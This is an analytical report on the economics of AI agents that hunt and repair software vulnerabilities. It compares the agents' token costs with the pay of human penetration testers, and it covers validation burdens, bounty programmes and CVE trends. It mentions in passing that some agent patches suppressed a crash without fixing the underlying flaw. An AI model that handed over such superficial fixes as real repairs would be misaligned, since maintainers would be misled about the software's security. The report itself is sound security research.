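An agent can succeed in CyberGym-E2E with a different bug from the one the researchers had in mind. Only 22.2% of GPT-5.4's runs also fixed the original flaw, and most of its other successes involved a different one. Because the code is old, others may already have found and repaired such a bug, so these successes do not count as zero-days. Shi and colleagues also found that a small fraction of patches blocked the crash where it appeared but left the underlying mistake in place. They recommend that developers review agents' patches before using them.

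The $15 ceiling also isn't directly comparable to the $1,200 per zero-day, because all the code in CyberGym-E2E, as in BountyBench, contained a known flaw. There was no such guarantee in CyberGym's discovery runs, and even GPT-5 found nothing in the great majority of the programs.

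## Are agents cheaper than people once human work is counted?

Agents usually cost less to run than a person earns for similar results, but checking their reports can cost more than running them. Whether agents are still cheaper once checking is included depends mainly on how many of their reports are correct and who has to check them.

### Agents and testers on the same network

The ARTEMIS study of December 2025 is the most direct comparison. Lin and colleagues gave ten professional penetration testers and several agents student-level access to the computer science networks of a large research university, which connect about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each tester $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. The ARTEMIS agent ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only what it found in the first ten.

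In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model assigns tasks to sub-agents, and a checking module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once in this study. One version used GPT-5 for everything, and the other used a mix of models from three companies as the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

Lin and colleagues scored findings on severity and technical difficulty. The mixed-model version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten testers. The GPT-5 version came seventh, ahead of five testers, although it beat the closest of them by only 0.2 points. Of the testers' 71 reports, 69 were valid, compared with nine of 11 for the mixed-model version and six of 11 for the GPT-5 version.

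| | Reports | Valid reports | Points | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked tester | 13 | 13 | 111.4 | $601 | $46 |
| Average of the ten testers | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 | $601 | $87 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 | $590 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 | $182 | $30 |

The costs in the table come from the study's totals. Over 16 hours, the mixed-model version cost $944.07 in model charges ($59 an hour) and the GPT-5 version cost $291.47 ($18.21 an hour). For the testers, Lin and colleagues cite an average US salary of $125,034, or about $60 an hour.

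The mixed-model version therefore cost almost the same per hour as a tester. It cost less per valid report than the average tester because it found more, but the top-ranked tester cost even less. The GPT-5 version cost about a third as much per valid report as the average tester, and its valid reports earned about nine points each, the same as the testers' average. Each version was run once, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for statistical tests.

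An hour of running an agent also produces different findings from an hour of a tester's time. Eight of the ten testers found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a tool for controlling computers from a web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported two minor misconfigurations instead. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the testers gave up on because their browsers refused its outdated encryption. Only one or two testers reported most of the 49 distinct vulnerabilities that people found, so hiring another tester brought new findings. The study doesn't show whether running ARTEMIS again would do the same.

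The agents' costs also leave out supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Paying one watcher a tester's wage would raise the cost per valid report to about $130 for either version, compared with $87 for the testers. The watchers were students, who would normally earn less than testers, and one person might be able to watch several agents. But a watcher paid more than $42 an hour would make the GPT-5 version cost more per hour than a tester.

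Salary, by contrast, understates what people cost. An employer also pays for benefits, equipment and time between jobs, and a client pays the testing firm's overheads and profit. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) puts average pay at $53.09 an hour but testing firms' rates at $100 to $300. At those rates, ten hours would cost a client $1,000 to $3,000. Lin and colleagues paid each tester $2,000, the middle of that range, which works out to $290 per valid report. By that standard ARTEMIS was far cheaper, though a company selling agent-run tests would also charge more than its token cost.

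Happe and Cito had already compared an agent's cost with a tester's hourly pay. Their agent attacked a simulated corporate network in six two-hour runs and took over user accounts at an average cost of $17.47 each. They didn't measure how many accounts a tester would take over in an hour. Their average also counts some accounts more than once. The six runs cost about $139 in total and compromised only five different accounts, or about $28 per account.

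### The cost of checking

Pesoli and colleagues proposed a fuller calculation in May 2026:

cost per accepted finding = (generation + validation + remediation packaging + triage) ÷ (candidates × share confirmed)

Generation is the cost of running the agents, including tokens and computing. Validation means reproducing the agents' reports and removing duplicates. Remediation packaging means preparing the tests, patch and explanation that maintainers need. Triage is the time maintainers spend prioritising the report, reviewing the patch and releasing it. Candidates are all the reports the agents produce, and the share confirmed is the fraction that turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

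Of the paper's three authors, Alfredo Pesoli works at Bynario, Herman Errico at Vanta, and Lorenzo Cavallaro at both University College London and Bynario. The paper cites Bynario's work as an example of AI-assisted bug hunting, so they have a commercial interest in arguing that the process around a model matters as much as the model. The arithmetic doesn't depend on that argument.

The share of candidates confirmed matters so much because somebody has to check every candidate, including the false ones. If each check costs $100, validation costs $111 per genuine finding when 90% of reports are correct, $500 when 20% are, and $2,000 when 5% are. The formula may still understate the burden on maintainers, because it includes triage costs only for accepted findings. When a finder sends reports without checking them, maintainers also spend time on the ones they reject.

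Rejecting false reports can use up most of an agent's profit. In BountyBench, the most successful detector, Codex CLI with o3-high, found bugs worth $3,720 in awards for $123 in tokens, which leaves $3,597. It also failed on 35 of the 40 tasks, after three attempts at each. If each failed task produced one plausible report, and a person needed an hour at $100 to reject it, the reviews would cost $3,500. The hour and the hourly rate are assumptions, and the calculation sets packaging and triage costs at zero.

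| Reports a person checks | Cost of checking | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $3,597 |
| One for each failed task (35) | $3,500 | $97 |
| One for every task (40) | $4,000 | −$403 |
| Every attempt at the failed tasks (105) | $10,500 | −$6,903 |

If a person had to check all 105 failed attempts, the agent would make money only if each check took less than about 20 minutes.

Most of this checking arguably needs no person, because BountyBench's agents submit scripts, and a computer can run each one and discard it if nothing happens. The failures may also include refusals, which need no checking, and real but unlisted bugs, which might have earned a bounty.

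This reply is strongest for memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm, and weaker for missing permission checks, such as the one in Lunary. Zhang and colleagues could confirm such bugs automatically because they had a repaired copy of the software, which someone hunting for unknown bugs doesn't have.

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, a field report from Arizona State University, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) had agents search about 25 web applications. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept they had already run on a local copy. A second round of automatic triage, which kept only flaws a remote attacker could use, removed about half. The researchers then checked the rest by hand and still found many false positives.

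In some cases the attack worked only in a test environment, and in others the agents had misunderstood the application. For example, one report warned that a user could reach another user's data through a connected service. The script worked as described, but there was no vulnerability because both users were supposed to have access to that data.

Bajaj and colleagues also used agents on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the results show where agents can save human work. One bug occurred when two operations happened to overlap, a kind of fault that is hard to diagnose from a crash report. The agent worked out the cause in several hours without help. It then spent two days failing to turn the bug into a working attack, until a human expert supplied the missing step. The attack won a $10,000 bounty, which took the expert's work as well as tokens to earn.

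### What companies' figures imply

Figures that Anthropic published in 2026 support the view that generating findings is now cheap. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that its Mythos Preview runs on OpenBSD cost at most $417 to $833 per reported finding, excluding the cost of any checking.

Pesoli and colleagues estimate the cost of checking from Anthropic's work on Firefox, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks. By Anthropic's count, the 112 reports yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report took between half an hour and two hours to validate, at $100 to $250 an hour. Validation would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability.

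Anthropic did not publish its model spending on this search. Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000, which adds $227 to $909 per vulnerability. On these assumptions, finding and validating one vulnerability costs roughly $480 to $3,450. Human checking accounts for about half of the lower figure and three-quarters of the higher one. Pesoli and colleagues present the ranges as a test of how much validation could matter, and nobody has measured the hours it actually takes.

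The estimate is harsh in that it counts the time spent on the other 90 reports toward the 22 vulnerabilities. Those reports also described genuine bugs, so that time could still improve Firefox. Counting it this way makes sense for someone who wants only security flaws, but less so for Mozilla, which makes the browser.

Turning a bug into an attack cost more. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox bugs and got two crude exploits, at about $2,000 each. Both worked only in a test version with some of the browser's defences removed.

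### Bounties change when reports multiply

As agents make good reports more common, organisations may pay less for each one. In the BountyBench example with one hour of checking per failed task, a 3% cut in awards would turn the $97 profit into a loss.

In April 2026 Google revised its rewards and bonuses for Android and Chrome to favour the reports it considers most valuable, according to Pesoli and colleagues. The new terms do not mean that bounties are disappearing, since Google paid out more than $17 million across its programmes in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. Pesoli and colleagues expect programmes to pay less for unverified reports and more for those that come with reliable proof, tests and a suggested patch. A finder could then earn more per report but would have to do more of the work.

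Two programmes now require proof with each report, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review led by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with two universities. Google's programme for open-source software changed its rules in March, and GitHub's did so in May. Nobody has yet measured whether requiring proof reduces the work of checking reports.

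Some of the bounties BountyBench used as prices are no longer offered, including those from the Internet Bug Bounty, which has stopped taking submissions. In January 2026, curl's maintainer announced the end of the project's bounty, after a year in which only about 5% of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities. An agent would still use the same number of tokens to find a new curl bug, but the old award no longer shows what the agent's owner could earn.

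### More reports, but no faster repairs

Lbath and colleagues' review is the broadest check on whether agents' reports have become reliable enough to reduce the cost of human work. They used AI agents to search and score more than 50,000 sources, and two authors reviewed each of the 128 results in the final timeline. They also analysed a decade of public vulnerability records.

The accuracy of agents' reports supports the optimists' case. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings that they assessed. Another security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a commercial agent. On one production codebase, 94.5% of the reports produced with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that anyone can download, were correct. By comparison, bounty programmes had judged 72% of 886 reports from the agent XBOW to be genuine as of June 2025.

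If checking a report costs $100, raising the share of correct reports from 72% to 90.6% lowers the validation cost per genuine finding from $139 to $110. Avoiding results like curl's in 2025, which imply $2,000 per genuine finding, saves more. By October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of high-quality reports. However, the high percentages come from some of the best systems on the targets they were tested on, and they don't measure the hours people spent before or after a report was sent.

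The evidence on repair is weaker. Agents have written fixes that maintainers accepted, including 72 from Google's CodeMender by October 2025, but few studies count how many of an agent's patches turn out to work. In one of the best results, OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair service for selected partners, later had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes. This low rate is encouraging, but a patch can stay in place without fully removing the flaw.

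The CVE catalogue added 89,749 records from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 added in the same months of 2025. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter list an AI system as the finder. Most records list no tool, so the true share is probably higher, but the review cannot show how much of the increase is due to AI.

The time from report to fix has hardly changed. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' reports to software makers, the median for fixed bugs was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. This could mean that software makers are coping with the extra reports, though cheaper discovery hasn't made repairs any faster. The median leaves out unfixed bugs and doesn't measure how many hours each repair took.

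The unfixed reports are more direct evidence for the critics' view. Of 1,871 Anthropic reports that an outside firm reviewed before they went to maintainers, 464 (25%) had led to a fix by November 2026, compared with 165 (5%) of 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly. Some of these reports were recent and may still lead to fixes. But if a quarter of reports lead to a fix, each fixed bug costs four times as much as each report, not counting the maintainers' time.

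Smaller, more selective programmes did much better. Maintainers fixed 82 of the 87 bugs that Google's Big Sleep agent reported. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the severity and age of the bugs, so the way reports were sent may not explain the whole gap.

Three software makers that scanned their own code also shipped many times more fixes than before. Mozilla, one of the three, reported 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview for a single Firefox release. It had connected the model to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates and reviewing patches. Such a company still pays for human work, but it already employs people who know the code and can release the fix. An outsider who sends the same reports to a volunteer project saves money on the search but leaves most of the remaining work to the volunteers.
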